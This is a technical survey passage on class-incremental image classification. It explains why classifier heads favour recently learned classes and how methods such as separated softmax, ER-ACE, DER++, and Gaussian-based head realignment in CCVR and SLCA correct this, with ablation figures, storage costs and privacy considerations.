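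Repetition probably made freezing look more effective than it would be in ordinary class-incremental learning, where classes never return and the loss never compares classes from different sessions. If cats return in a session that also contains cows, the masked loss compares the two directly and so determines their relative scores.

### Why distillation doesn't correct the bias

The usual distillation loss, which is meant to protect old classes, does not include the outputs for new ones, as Zhao and colleagues observed. Like the masked loss, it therefore does not change when the same vector is added to all the new weight vectors. The level of the new logits depends on cross-entropy, which favours the new classes.

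Giving distillation more weight does not remove the bias toward new classes. Wu and colleagues weighted the distillation loss by the share of old classes, so with 80 old and 20 new classes it had a weight of 0.8 and cross-entropy had 0.2, but their network was still strongly biased.

Distillation can also pass on the previous network's bias. Ahn and colleagues classified each new task's images with the previous network, which had not yet learned the correct classes. It assigned most of them to the task it had learned last. Distillation uses these outputs as targets, so the next network learns to favour that task over earlier ones. To avoid this, they computed a separate softmax for each old task, so that the targets contain no comparison between tasks.

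They tested both versions on ImageNet in ten tasks with 20,000 exemplars. The correction in the second row combines their separated softmax, explained below, with the larger share of exemplars. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Correction of the bias | No distillation | Distillation over all old classes | Distillation per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| Separated softmax | 59.3 | 64.5 | 65.3 |

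Ordinary distillation added only 1.1 points to the biased network but 5.2 points to the corrected one, so the bias had been masking most of distillation's benefit.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Maintaining Fairness in Logit-based Knowledge Distillation for Class-Incremental Learning* that the two losses conflict directly, because cross-entropy has to change the logits to accommodate new classes, while strict distillation holds the old logits at their previous values. Their method normalises the logits of both networks over all classes, instead of only the old ones, before comparing them. Normalising usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. The new logits then affect the comparison, and the network has to preserve the relations between logits instead of their exact values. Gao and colleagues report consistent improvements from adding this step to existing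 methods.

In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a method whose distillation does cover the new classes. The method, DER++, is a version of dark experience replay (unrelated to the DER that adds new parts to the network). It stores each exemplar with the logits the network gave it at the time. The head has outputs for all 100 classes from the start, so a stored cat photograph comes with scores for classes the network has not yet learned. Later training has to match these scores too, which keeps the scores of new classes from rising on old images.

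With 500 exemplars on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy was 37.6%. It fell to 22.5% when Deng and colleagues stopped matching the scores of the later classes. The exact values of these scores hardly mattered, since replacing them all with $-2$ worked about as well. The values mattered more for classes that the network already knew, where just swapping scores among the wrong classes within each task lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

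Deng and colleagues then added one number to all the last task's logits, chosen so that the task's mean predicted probability equalled its share of the classes. Such an offset can only change choices between the last task and earlier ones. In a new set of training runs, dropping the later classes' scores lowered performance by 14.9 points without the offset and 1.8 with it, while swapping the known classes' scores lowered it by 4.3 points without the offset and 4.0 with it. Matching the later classes' scores had therefore mainly kept old and new tasks in balance, whereas the known classes' scores contained knowledge that no offset could restore.

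### Separating old and new classes in the loss

When exemplars are available, changing the cross-entropy loss can also keep new images from pushing old weight vectors away. The separated softmax of Ahn and colleagues computes the loss over only the new classes for new images and only the old classes for exemplars. A new photograph of a horse therefore does not change the cat vector, and vice versa for a stored photograph of a cat. On ImageNet in ten tasks with 10,000 exemplars, their full method averaged 64.5% accuracy, against 45.8% for plain replay and 56.4% for BiC.

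The success of separate softmaxes is somewhat surprising, because neither softmax compares old classes with new ones, such as a cat with a horse. The offset between the two groups is therefore still undetermined. One plausible reason they work is that the exemplars keep training the old weight vectors on the current backbone, so these vectors continue to match its features. If so, a mismatch between weight vectors and features may do more to favour recent tasks than the missing comparison between old and new classes does.

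In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022) found that omitting this comparison, as the separated softmax does, led to poor learning of the current task when each new image arrived only once. Their alternative, ER-ACE, compares new images only with the classes in the current batch, the small group of images used for one training step, but compares replayed images with all classes. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists the restriction to classes in the batch as a common remedy known as the "labels trick". With ER-ACE, a new horse photograph doesn't affect the cat vector at first. The network learns to tell horses from cats later, by replaying stored examples of both.

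Caccia and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, split into five tasks, with room to store 20 images per class. Plain replay reached 26.7% accuracy, the separated softmax 35.1% and ER-ACE 42.6%. Much of the advantage over plain replay disappeared when they also trained on randomly altered copies of the images. Plain replay then reached 40.3%, the separated softmax 38.3% and ER-ACE 43.4%. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, the separated softmax reached 25.0%, close to ER-ACE's 25.8%. Caccia and colleagues explain that the separated softmax's weakness on the current task matters little when that task is only one of 20.

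Deng and colleagues later compared ER-ACE with plain replay on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with 50 passes over each task's data. ER-ACE led by 12.8 points. When they added a separate offset to each network's logits for the last task, that lead fell to 0.3 points, whereas dark experience replay and DER++ still led plain replay by 4.8 and 5.7 points. So in this setting, adding one suitable number to the newest logits after training could achieve nearly all of what ER-ACE gained by changing the loss.

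## How do stored means and covariances realign the head?

Retraining the head on all the real data, as Wu and colleagues did to measure its bias, is impossible for a learner that has deleted its old images. But the head never receives an image, only a feature vector. To retrain it, one therefore needs only feature vectors that resemble those of the old classes, and one can draw these at random from a description of how each class's features are distributed. The usual description consists of a mean and a covariance. For a class $c$ with $N_c$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_{N_c}$, they are

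$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c - 1}\sum_{i} \bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

The mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$. The covariance $\Sigma_c$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and each of the other entries measures how strongly two features vary together. The Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu_c, \Sigma_c)$ then stands in for the missing data.

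### From FearNet to SLCA

In 1995, Robins proposed feeding random inputs to a network, recording the labels it gave them and mixing these pairs into later training. *FearNet* (Kemker and Kanan, 2017) replaced the random inputs with samples drawn from class statistics. FearNet keeps recent examples in a memory and older classes in a network that classifies inputs and also learns to compress and reconstruct them. For each class, it stores the mean and covariance of the compressed vectors. Usually after every ten new classes, it samples from Gaussians with these means and covariances, reconstructs inputs from the samples and trains the network on these and the recent examples. To keep the training data balanced, it generates as many samples for each old class as the recent classes have on average.

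Two methods from 2021 feed the samples directly to the head. *Prototype Augmentation and Self-Supervision for Incremental Learning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced PASS, which stores only the mean of each class. While the network trains on a new task, PASS adds random noise to the old means and feeds these noisy means to the head alongside the features of new images. The noise has the same variance in every direction and for every class. This variance can be set to the average feature variance in the first task, since that average changed little in later tasks.

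Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Class-Incremental Learning via Dual Augmentation*, also store the covariances, so the noise follows the shape of each class. Their method, IL2A, avoids drawing samples by minimising an upper bound on the average loss over infinitely many of them. For Gaussian features of an old class $k$, and leaving out the constants that a head may add, the bound is

$$\log \sum_j \exp\Bigl( (w_j - w_k)\cdot \mu_k + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(w_j - w_k)^\top \Sigma_k\, (w_j - w_k) \Bigr)$$

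where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the noise. Without the second term, this would be the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the class mean. The second term increases the loss if class $k$ varies a lot in the direction that separates it from class $j$. *PASS++* (2024) allows both explicit and implicit samples.

PASS and IL2A replay old classes during training, so they also affect the backbone. The replayed cat features keep the cat class's weight vector in place. The loss on a new cow photograph includes the cat class, so the backbone learns to produce cow features that do not match the cat vector.

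The idea of correcting the head after training, instead of during it, came from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared network without sending their data to a central server. Each device may hold mostly images of a few classes, which biases the head. In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained on different devices differed most in the head. Constraining the head during training changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point at most, while retraining it afterwards on all the real data added 3.9 to 6.2 points. They explain that constraints during training also affect the backbone and may make its features worse.

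Collecting real data on the server would defeat the purpose of federated learning, so their method, CCVR, has each device send only a mean and covariance per class. The server combines them and retrains the head on samples from the resulting Gaussians. If device $k$ holds $N_k$ of a class's $N$ images, the combined statistics are

$$\mu = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,\mu_k, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\Bigl[\sum_k (N_k - 1)\,\Sigma_k + \sum_k N_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top - N\mu\mu^\top\Bigr]$$

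The formula gives exactly the same result as computing the statistics from all the images at once. Suppose a feature has the values 1 and 3 for the cats on one device, and 5 and 7 for those on another. The means are 2 and 6, and both variances are 2. The formula gives a mean of 4 and a variance of 6.67, which are the mean and variance of all four values. Kemker and Kanan left open how to update a class's statistics if the class returns in a later session. This formula would work, provided the backbone had not changed in between.

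In 2023, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to pre-trained transformers. Their method, SLCA, combines the slow learner with classifier alignment. They found that aligning the head during training instead of afterwards lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 27.89 points.

### The procedure

SLCA carries out the first three steps after each task and the last two before each test.

1. Train the backbone and the new classes' weight vectors on the task's data, using the masked softmax loss and the slow learner's two learning rates.
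2. Pass the task's training images through the backbone and compute $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ for each new class.
3. Store these statistics and discard the images.
4. Draw 256 feature vectors from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_c, \Sigma_c)$ for every class seen so far, and label each vector with its class.
5. Hold the backbone fixed and retrain the head on these vectors with the full softmax loss.

For 100 classes, step 4 produces 25,600 vectors. Steps 4 and 5 change neither the backbone nor the stored statistics, so the learner can repeat them whenever an up-to-date head is needed, even if the number of future tasks is unknown. The two steps also work with other ways of training the backbone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add them to elastic weight consolidation and to BiC in *Supplementary Material for SLCA*.

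The exact number of samples doesn't seem critical. In a federated experiment on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, Luo and colleagues raised accuracy from 58.55% to 61.07% with 50 samples per class, 62.29% with 500 and 62.68% with 2,000. Retraining on all the real data gave 64.70%. When the classes were spread more evenly across devices, 50 samples did about as well as 1,000.

### Drawing a sample

Random number generators readily supply a vector $z$ of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. To give such a vector the covariance of a class, one first factorises the covariance as $\Sigma = LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. This matrix is the Cholesky factor, and the sample is

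$$r = \mu + Lz$$

The covariance of $z$ is the identity matrix $I$, so that of $r$ is $L I L^\top = \Sigma$, as required. For example, suppose that a class has two features and the statistics

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the generator returns $z = (0.5, -1)$, then $Lz = (1, -1.5)$ and the sample is $(4, -0.5)$. The first random number affects both features, which is how the samples reproduce the correlation between them. The learner needs to factorise each covariance only once, however many samples it draws.

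If the learner stores only variances, $L$ is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations, so each feature varies independently. In PASS, all the diagonal entries are equal.

The factorisation fails if the class's features have no variance in some direction. The features of thirty sparrow photographs vary in at most 29 independent directions around their mean, out of 768 in a ViT-B/16. Benchmarks with this few images per class, such as CUB-200, therefore require adjusting the covariance first, usually by adding a small number to each diagonal entry.

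In *Efficient Non-Exemplar Class-Incremental Learning with Retrospective Feature Synthesis*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that the uniform noise in PASS makes classes overlap. They instead sample from each class's own Gaussian and keep only the most probable of 1,000 draws. This filter is fairly weak because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost all draws are about equally far from the mean. In 768 dimensions, the most probable of 1,000 draws is typically only about 8% closer to the mean than an average draw, measured relative to the class's spread.

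### Why this removes the bias

The sampled data includes all classes in equal numbers. With 100 classes, one pass pulls each class's weight vector toward that class's features 256 times and pushes it away from other classes' features 25,344 times, whether the class was learned first or last. Shuffling the samples also removes any advantage a class would get from being learned most recently.

The full softmax loss now compares the scores for cat and cow on samples of both, so training determines the offset between tasks. If the head adds a separate constant to each class's score, training also moves the mean predicted probability of every class toward 1/100, its share of a balanced test set.

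The backbone may have changed since the learner stored the statistics, though, so the samples may no longer match the old classes' features. For this reason, SLCA++ slightly shrinks the means of older classes, and *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2026) recalibrates the covariances after each task.

A one-feature example shows how realignment affects errors. Suppose an old class and a new class are Gaussian, with means of 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 each, and the head labels every input above some boundary as new. A biased head with its boundary at 1 misclassifies 15.9% of old inputs but only 0.1% of new ones. Retraining on equal numbers of samples from the two Gaussians moves the boundary to about 2, halfway between the means, where the head misclassifies 2.3% of each class. The error on the new class rises slightly, but the average error falls from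 8.0% to 2.3%.

This bias amounts to an excess in the new class's logit. For these two Gaussians, the new class's logit should exceed the old one's by $4x - 8$, which is zero at $x = 2$. The boundary moves to 1 if the new logit is too high by 4. A network would learn this excess if the new class were about 55 times as common in its training data, since $e^4 \approx 55$. The 22.5 to 1 imbalance on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars would put the boundary at about 1.2, and the head would misclassify 11% of old inputs.

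### Which boundaries a linear head can reach

The best boundary between two equally common classes runs through the points where both are equally probable. If two Gaussians have the same covariance $\Sigma$, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

$$\log \frac{p(f \mid \text{new})}{p(f \mid \text{old})} = (\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})^\top \Sigma^{-1} f + \text{constant}$$

This is linear in the feature vector $f$, so the best possible boundary between the classes is flat, and a linear head with an added constant for each class can represent it.

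If the covariances differ, an extra term remains:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, f^\top \bigl(\Sigma_{\text{old}}^{-1} - \Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1}\bigr) f$$

The best boundary is then curved, and a linear head can only approximate it. Sampling from each class's own covariance affects where the head puts its flat boundary but cannot make it curved.

The approximation loses little accuracy when the means are far apart. Suppose the new class in the example has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The best rule then labels inputs between $-4.33$ and $1.66$ as old and everything else as new. A linear head can place only one boundary, but placing it at $1.66$ works almost as well because only about one in 60,000 inputs from the new class falls below $-4.33$.

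A linear head loses much accuracy when classes differ mainly in their spread. Suppose both classes have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the old class and 3 for the new one. Labelling inputs within 1.57 of zero as old and the rest as new gives an accuracy of 74%, while a single boundary gives at most 62%. Training with cross-entropy would not find that boundary, because by symmetry the loss is lowest when the head ignores the feature and gives each class a probability of one half.

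### Logit normalisation

SLCA changes the loss in step 5 to keep the logits from growing without limit. Even when the head already classifies every sample correctly, training can lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up the logits. For instance, if the first class is correct, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises its probability from 0.665 to 0.867 and lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 without changing the prediction. Zhang and colleagues warn that prolonged training can therefore make the head overconfident, in the sense of poorly calibrated rather than biased toward recent tasks, and that this may harm its accuracy on test images.

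Their remedy divides the logits by the length of the logit vector and by a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1 before the softmax:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{o_y / (\tau \lVert o \rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{o_j / (\tau \lVert o \rVert)}}, \qquad \lVert o \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j o_j^2}$$

The normalised logit vector always has a length of $1/\tau = 10$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 8.94, 4.47 and 0, and so do logits of 4, 2 and 0. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor therefore no longer lowers the loss, and training can lower it only by changing their proportions.

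Like temperature scaling, normalisation divides all of an image's logits by the same positive number, so it does not change the predicted class.

The temperature is necessary because, with 100 classes, a logit vector of length 1 cannot give the correct class a probability above 2.7%. A length of 10 raises this limit to 99.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that the exact temperature made little difference.

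Leaving out the normalisation at test time changes the probabilities but not the predictions. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the change by its effect on accuracy, which doesn't show whether the realigned head is well calibrated.

### Storage

A full covariance matrix of ViT-B/16 features has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up 2.36 MB per class, or 236 MB for 100 classes. The same space would hold about 1,567 uncompressed colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or almost 16 per class. An exemplar-free method therefore does not necessarily need less memory than one that keeps exemplars.

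| Stored for 100 classes | Size |
|---|---|
| Means and full covariances | 236 MB |
| Means and one half of each covariance | 118 MB |
| Means and a single shared covariance | 2.7 MB |
| Means and variances | 0.6 MB |
| 20 uncompressed 224-pixel images per class | 301 MB |
| All 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, uncompressed at their original 32 × 32 pixels | 154 MB |

The second row of the table loses no information because a covariance matrix is symmetric, so the entries below the diagonal repeat those above it. The last row is less favorable to the method, because the full covariances for CIFAR-100 take up more space than the entire training set they are supposed to replace.

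Zhang and colleagues say that they store the mean and covariance instead of the feature vectors to save memory. A full covariance saves memory only for classes with more than about 768 training images, or half as many if the learner stores each symmetric entry once. The feature vectors for the 500 images in a CIFAR-100 class would take up 1.54 MB, less than the full covariance, and those for the 30 images in a CUB-200 class would take up only 0.09 MB. On benchmarks of this size, only the more compact versions save memory.

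Storing only variances instead of full covariances takes far less storage than any other option in the table. The means and variances for 100 classes total 153,600 numbers, equal to 0.18% of the backbone's parameter count. Zhang and colleagues report that this simplification lowered accuracy by at most 0.61 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.83 points on ImageNet-R.

Replacing full covariances with variances hurt FearNet much more than SLCA. Kemker and Kanan measured FearNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 relative to a network trained on all the data at once and averaged it over the sessions. This ratio fell from 0.959 to 0.800 with variances alone, while the model shrank from 10.7 to 3.8 MB. Accuracy on the newest class rose from 80.5% to 87.7%, so the drop came entirely from older classes. Apparently, poor samples of old classes can let some of the bias toward new ones return. It is hard to tell why the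 correlations mattered more in FearNet, because it differs from SLCA in many ways, including its much smaller feature vectors and the step that reconstructs inputs from them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise in *SLCA++*, which is to keep one covariance for all classes and update it with each new class:

$$\Sigma \leftarrow 0.9\,\Sigma + 0.1\,\Sigma_c$$

A shared covariance preserves correlations between features and takes little memory, but the average is heavily weighted toward recent classes. With ten classes per task, the latest task contributes about 65% of it. The paper reports the loss in accuracy for variances but not for a shared covariance.

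### Running time

Realignment took between 0.67% and 5% of SLCA's total running time, depending on the benchmark. It is fast because the samples are feature vectors, so they don't have to pass through the backbone. Computing the logits of all 25,600 samples for 100 classes takes about 2 billion multiplications, while processing a single image with a ViT-B/16 takes roughly 17 billion. With supervised pre-training, the slow learner trains on each CIFAR-100 image twenty times.

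The computation grows with the square of the number of classes, since each additional class adds both samples and logits. For 1,000 classes, one pass over the samples would take about 200 billion multiplications, no more than the backbone uses to process a dozen images.

### Privacy

Researchers often justify exemplar-free learning by privacy, but there is little evidence on how much the stored statistics reveal. Luo and colleagues ran a small test in which they tried to reconstruct images from feature vectors by inverting a ResNet-50, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet. When they used the features of a single image, the kind of object was generally recognisable in the reconstruction. Using the mean of three images' features produced a picture that looked very different from all three, with objects that were hard to identify. They conclude that sending such statistics is "basically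 privacy-preserving" against this attack.

The test supports a narrower conclusion, because it used only the mean, while CCVR and SLCA also store the covariance. If a class has only two images, the mean and covariance determine both feature vectors exactly. The vectors lie on opposite sides of the mean, and the covariance gives their distance from it and the direction of the line through them. With three images, only an angle of rotation and a possible reflection remain unknown. An attacker who could narrow down that angle would have vectors of the kind that Luo and colleagues turned back into recognisable pictures.

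The number of unknown angles grows quickly with class size, reaching 406 for 30 images, which means that many different sets of feature vectors fit the same statistics. Exact recovery is therefore much less of a concern for the usual benchmarks than for a federated device that holds two or three images of a class. This is not a formal guarantee of privacy, and Luo and colleagues suggest combining their method with other privacy techniques.

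The stored mean also still captures what a class's images have in common when the class is larger. Zhu and colleagues introduce incremental learning with a face recognition system that has to learn new people. If each person is a class, the stored mean describes that person's face, however many photographs were averaged.

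## How much accuracy does realignment recover?

Realigning the head raises SLCA's last accuracy by 2.67 to 17.99 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues measured this by ablation, adding or removing parts of the method one at a time. They used a ViT-B/16 pre-trained with supervision on ImageNet-21K and split each benchmark into ten tasks. The table gives last accuracy in per cent.

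| Version | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars-196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with one learning rate | 41.77 | 26.95 | 40.02 | 27.57 |
| Slow learner | 88.86 | 71.80 | 68.07 | 49.74 |
| Slow learner, aligned | 90.70 | 74.41 | 83.20 | 67.90 |
| Slow learner, aligned with logit normalisation | 91.53 | 77.00 | 84.71 | 67.73 |
| Joint training | 93.22 | 79.60 | 88.00 | 80.31 |

Alignment with logit normalisation closes 61% of the slow learner's gap to joint training on CIFAR-100, 67% on ImageNet-R, 83% on CUB-200 and 59% on Cars-196. The gain on CUB-200 is 16.64 points. Zhang and colleagues give it as 19.64 in their text and again in *SLCA++*, but that doesn't match the accuracies in their table.

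Realignment adds more accuracy on the two fine-grained benchmarks than on the two coarse-grained ones. It adds 16.64 points on CUB-200 and 17.99 on Cars-196, on top of the slow learner's gains of 28.05 and 22.17 over ordinary fine-tuning. On the coarse-grained CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, the slow learner provides most of the improvement, with gains of 47.09 and 44.85 points, and realignment adds 2.67 and 5.20.

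This comparison measures only the accuracy that realignment adds to the slow learner's gains. The ablation has no row for ordinary fine-tuning with a realigned head, so it doesn't show how much realignment would recover without the slow learner. The recovery would probably be limited, because large training steps would soon make the stored statistics out of date.

### With the backbone frozen

The cleanest test of realignment freezes the backbone at its pre-trained weights. An image then yields the same features after the last task as after the first, so the stored means and covariances do not become outdated, and any gain must come from the classifier head.

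| Frozen backbone | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars-196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head trained in sequence | 63.75 | 34.64 | 60.44 | 24.51 |
| Head aligned | 75.64 | 50.73 | 82.71 | 54.45 |
| Gain | 11.89 | 16.09 | 22.27 | 29.94 |

Realignment improves accuracy more here than it does with the slow learner on every benchmark. It also reduces the spread between runs, from ±14.3 to ±0.21 points on ImageNet-R and from ±6.90 to ±0.16 points on Cars-196. One would expect this if the masked loss leaves the offsets between tasks undetermined, since they would then vary by chance from run to run.

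The gains from realignment and the slow learner depend on which is added first. On CUB-200, adding the slow learner to the frozen backbone gains 7.63 points, and then adding realignment gains another 15.13. In the opposite order, realignment gains 22.27 points and the slow learner only 0.49. On CIFAR-100, realignment gains 11.89 points if added first and 1.84 if added second, so a statement such as "alignment adds two points on CIFAR-100" holds only when the slow learner is already in place.

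Zhang and colleagues cite the poor results of the frozen backbone as evidence that the backbone has to keep learning. Results on three of the benchmarks still support this after realignment, with the slow learner 13 to 24 points better than the frozen backbone. On CUB-200, however, most of the frozen backbone's apparent weakness came from the head. The pre-trained features were already almost good enough for birds, perhaps because ImageNet contains many photographs of them.

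### Why similar classes gain more

A biased head does more damage when the margin between classes is thin. The earlier example of two Gaussian classes shows how much more, if one places the new class's mean at $m$ instead of 4. When the new class's logit is too high by $b$, the boundary lies at

$$x = \frac{m}{2} - \frac{b}{m}$$

The boundary should be at $m/2$, and the same bias moves it further from there when the means are closer together. More images also lie near the boundary between close classes. The table shows the average error for a bias of 4.

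| Distance between the means | Biased head | Realigned head | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 8.0% | 2.3% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 42.1% | 15.9% | 26.3 |

When the old and new classes are a distance of 2 apart, the biased head labels 84% of the old class as new. Realignment corrects most of these errors, but the two classes overlap so much that even the best boundary has an error of 15.9%.

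The random split into tasks adds to the problem. When 200 bird species are split into ten tasks of 20, two given sparrow species land in the same task only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, the slow learner never compares their scores during training. The proportion is nearly the same for CIFAR-100, but few pairs of its classes are similar enough for this to matter.

Results for other methods also suggest that the head is the main problem on fine-grained data. Zhang and colleagues combined the slow learner with elastic weight consolidation and with learning without forgetting, a distillation method. Elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy by only 0.25 points on CUB-200 and 2.76 on Cars-196, and learning without forgetting by 1.68 and 0.20. BiC, which corrects the logits directly and kept 1,000 exemplars in this test, gained 13.84 and 13.36 points. Some of BiC's gain may come from training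 the backbone on exemplars, but it exceeds the other methods' gains by more than 10 points on both datasets.

### Normalisation and timing

Logit normalisation accounts for about half of the gain on ImageNet-R, where alignment alone adds 2.61 points and normalisation adds another 2.59. Normalisation adds 0.83 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.51 on CUB-200. On Cars-196, accuracy falls by 0.17 points with normalisation, which is well within the variation between runs.

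With a frozen backbone, normalisation makes no difference on CIFAR-100 and lowers accuracy on Cars-196 by 1.02 points. With self-supervised pre-training and the backbone still frozen, it raises accuracy on Cars-196 by 5.99 points. The ablation does not show why the effects on Cars-196 differ. Normalisation is meant to limit the damage from long training, so one possible explanation is that the alignment stage trains for too long in some settings but not in others.

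The timing of alignment strongly affects accuracy. On CIFAR-100, aligning the head during training lowered accuracy by about ten times as much as aligning it afterwards raised it.

### Self-supervised pre-training

Zhang and colleagues repeated the ablation with a backbone pre-trained without labels. They used MoCo v3, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image.

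| Self-supervised pre-training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars-196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 81.47 | 64.43 | 61.67 | 52.91 |
| Slow learner, aligned with logit normalisation | 85.27 | 68.07 | 73.01 | 66.04 |
| Joint training | 89.11 | 72.80 | 79.55 | 74.52 |
| Remaining gap | 3.84 | 4.73 | 6.54 | 8.48 |

Realignment again helps most on birds and cars, with gains of 11.34 and 13.13 points, compared with 3.80 on CIFAR-100 and 3.64 on ImageNet-R. But it closes only half of the gap to joint training on CIFAR-100 and 43% on ImageNet-R, less than with supervised pre-training. This may be due to the lack of labels or to the smaller pre-training dataset, since this backbone learned from ImageNet-1K rather than the much larger ImageNet-21K.

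These figures may be better than self-supervised pre-training usually gives. When the network was pre-trained with MAE, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts of images, joint training did about as well as with MoCo v3, but the slow learner did far worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MoCo v3's features need much smaller changes than MAE's to fit the new tasks.

They say the remaining gap on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R is less than 2% with supervised pre-training and less than 4% with unsupervised pre-training. Their tables support this for CIFAR-100 but not for ImageNet-R, where the gaps are 2.60 and 4.73 points.

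The largest gap is on Cars-196 with supervised pre-training, where the aligned head is still 12.58 points below joint training. Linear probes on the backbone's features came close to joint training, so the backbone is probably not the main reason. The artificial samples must therefore be worse training data than the real features, either because they represent the classes badly or because the backbone has changed since the learner stored the statistics.

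### SLCA++

In *SLCA++*, Zhang and colleagues changed both stages of the method, slightly shrinking the stored means of older classes and replacing the training loss with symmetric cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy produces the largest gradients for difficult images, and in sequential training these gradients pull the backbone toward the current task. The symmetric version adds a second term in which the prediction and the label swap roles, which makes the gradients from easy and difficult images more equal.

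They also offer a version that trains the backbone with low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, which it trains along with the backbone's smaller components. This reduces the number of trained parameters from 85.80 million to 0.64 million. The table compares this version with and without alignment.

| Pre-training and version | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars-196 |
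|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, not aligned | 89.86 | 76.41 | 79.80 | 63.68 |
| Supervised, aligned | 91.46 | 78.09 | 86.59 | 73.97 |
| Self-supervised, not aligned | 81.83 | 66.63 | 65.30 | 58.99 |
| Self-supervised, aligned | 84.77 | 69.01 | 75.48 | 69.71 |

With supervised pre-training, alignment now adds 6.79 points on CUB-200 and 10.29 on Cars-196, compared with 16.64 and 17.99 in the original method. The gains are smaller because accuracy before alignment is already much higher, at 79.80% instead of 68.07% on CUB-200. The gap to joint training also shrinks, to 1.41 points on CUB-200 and 6.34 on Cars-196.

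When Zhang and colleagues train all the weights, they credit symmetric cross-entropy with raising accuracy on Cars-196 from 67.73% to 72.20%. But 67.73% is also the figure from 2023, before they began to shrink the stored means. The ablation has no separate row for the shrinking, which may account for part of the 4.47-point gain.

Small choices in training the backbone can matter as much as alignment. In the version that updates the backbone through two small matrices, one matrix normally starts from random numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead start it from the main directions of the pre-trained weights. Without this step, accuracy on Cars-196 falls from 73.97% to 65.37%, even with an aligned head.

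### What an ablation by a method's own designers can show

All of these with-and-without comparisons come from the group that designed the method. Such ablations isolate the effect of one part well, because the versions share the same code, data and pre-trained weights. They are less reliable for estimating how large the effect would be elsewhere, because designers usually tune the full method more than the reduced versions and choose which combinations to test.

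Sequential fine-tuning is an example. Earlier papers trained it with an unsuitable learning rate, which made their own methods look better by comparison. Nothing suggests an error that large in SLCA's results without alignment, but a few points of the gain could depend on the settings. This is less of a concern for the frozen-backbone results, where only the head's settings matter and the gains are 12 to 30 points.

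The best independent check comes from *InfLoRA* (2024), which proposes a different method. It reports accuracies for SLCA of 91.06% on CIFAR-100 and 77.34% on ImageNet-R, within half a point of the original figures. These results confirm the accuracy of the complete method but don't show how much of it is due to alignment.

*InfLoRA* also reports that its method improves when combined with alignment, reaching 91.59% on CIFAR-100 and 79.78% on ImageNet-R. The alignment used ordinary cross-entropy, so aligned heads can reach this level without the slow learner or logit normalisation.

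### MOS and the papers that followed

Alignment has since become a standard component, and several newer methods include it with no measurement of what it adds. *MOS* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a separate set of adapters for each task. To keep the adapters compatible, it blends the new ones with the average of all earlier ones after every training step, in a ratio of nine to one.

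At test time, the network must select which task's adapters to use. It starts with the first task's adapters and predicts a class. It then switches to the adapters for the task containing that class and predicts again, repeating this step until the predicted class belongs to the task whose adapters are in use. Finally, it adds the logits from these adapters to those from the first task's adapters and predicts the class with the highest total.

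MOS also aligns the head before each test, using 240 samples per class from stored Gaussians. The effect of this alignment is unknown, because Sun and colleagues describe it only in the appendix and never remove it. Their ablation covers only the blending, the search for the right adapters and the final addition, each of which raised accuracy on ImageNet-R. Alignment is probably especially important in MOS, because a head that favours recent classes could also select the wrong adapters.

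On CUB-200 split into 20 tasks, MOS reached 90.12% accuracy and SLCA 82.19%. Both methods align the head, so the difference must come from something else, and the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy realignment recovers.

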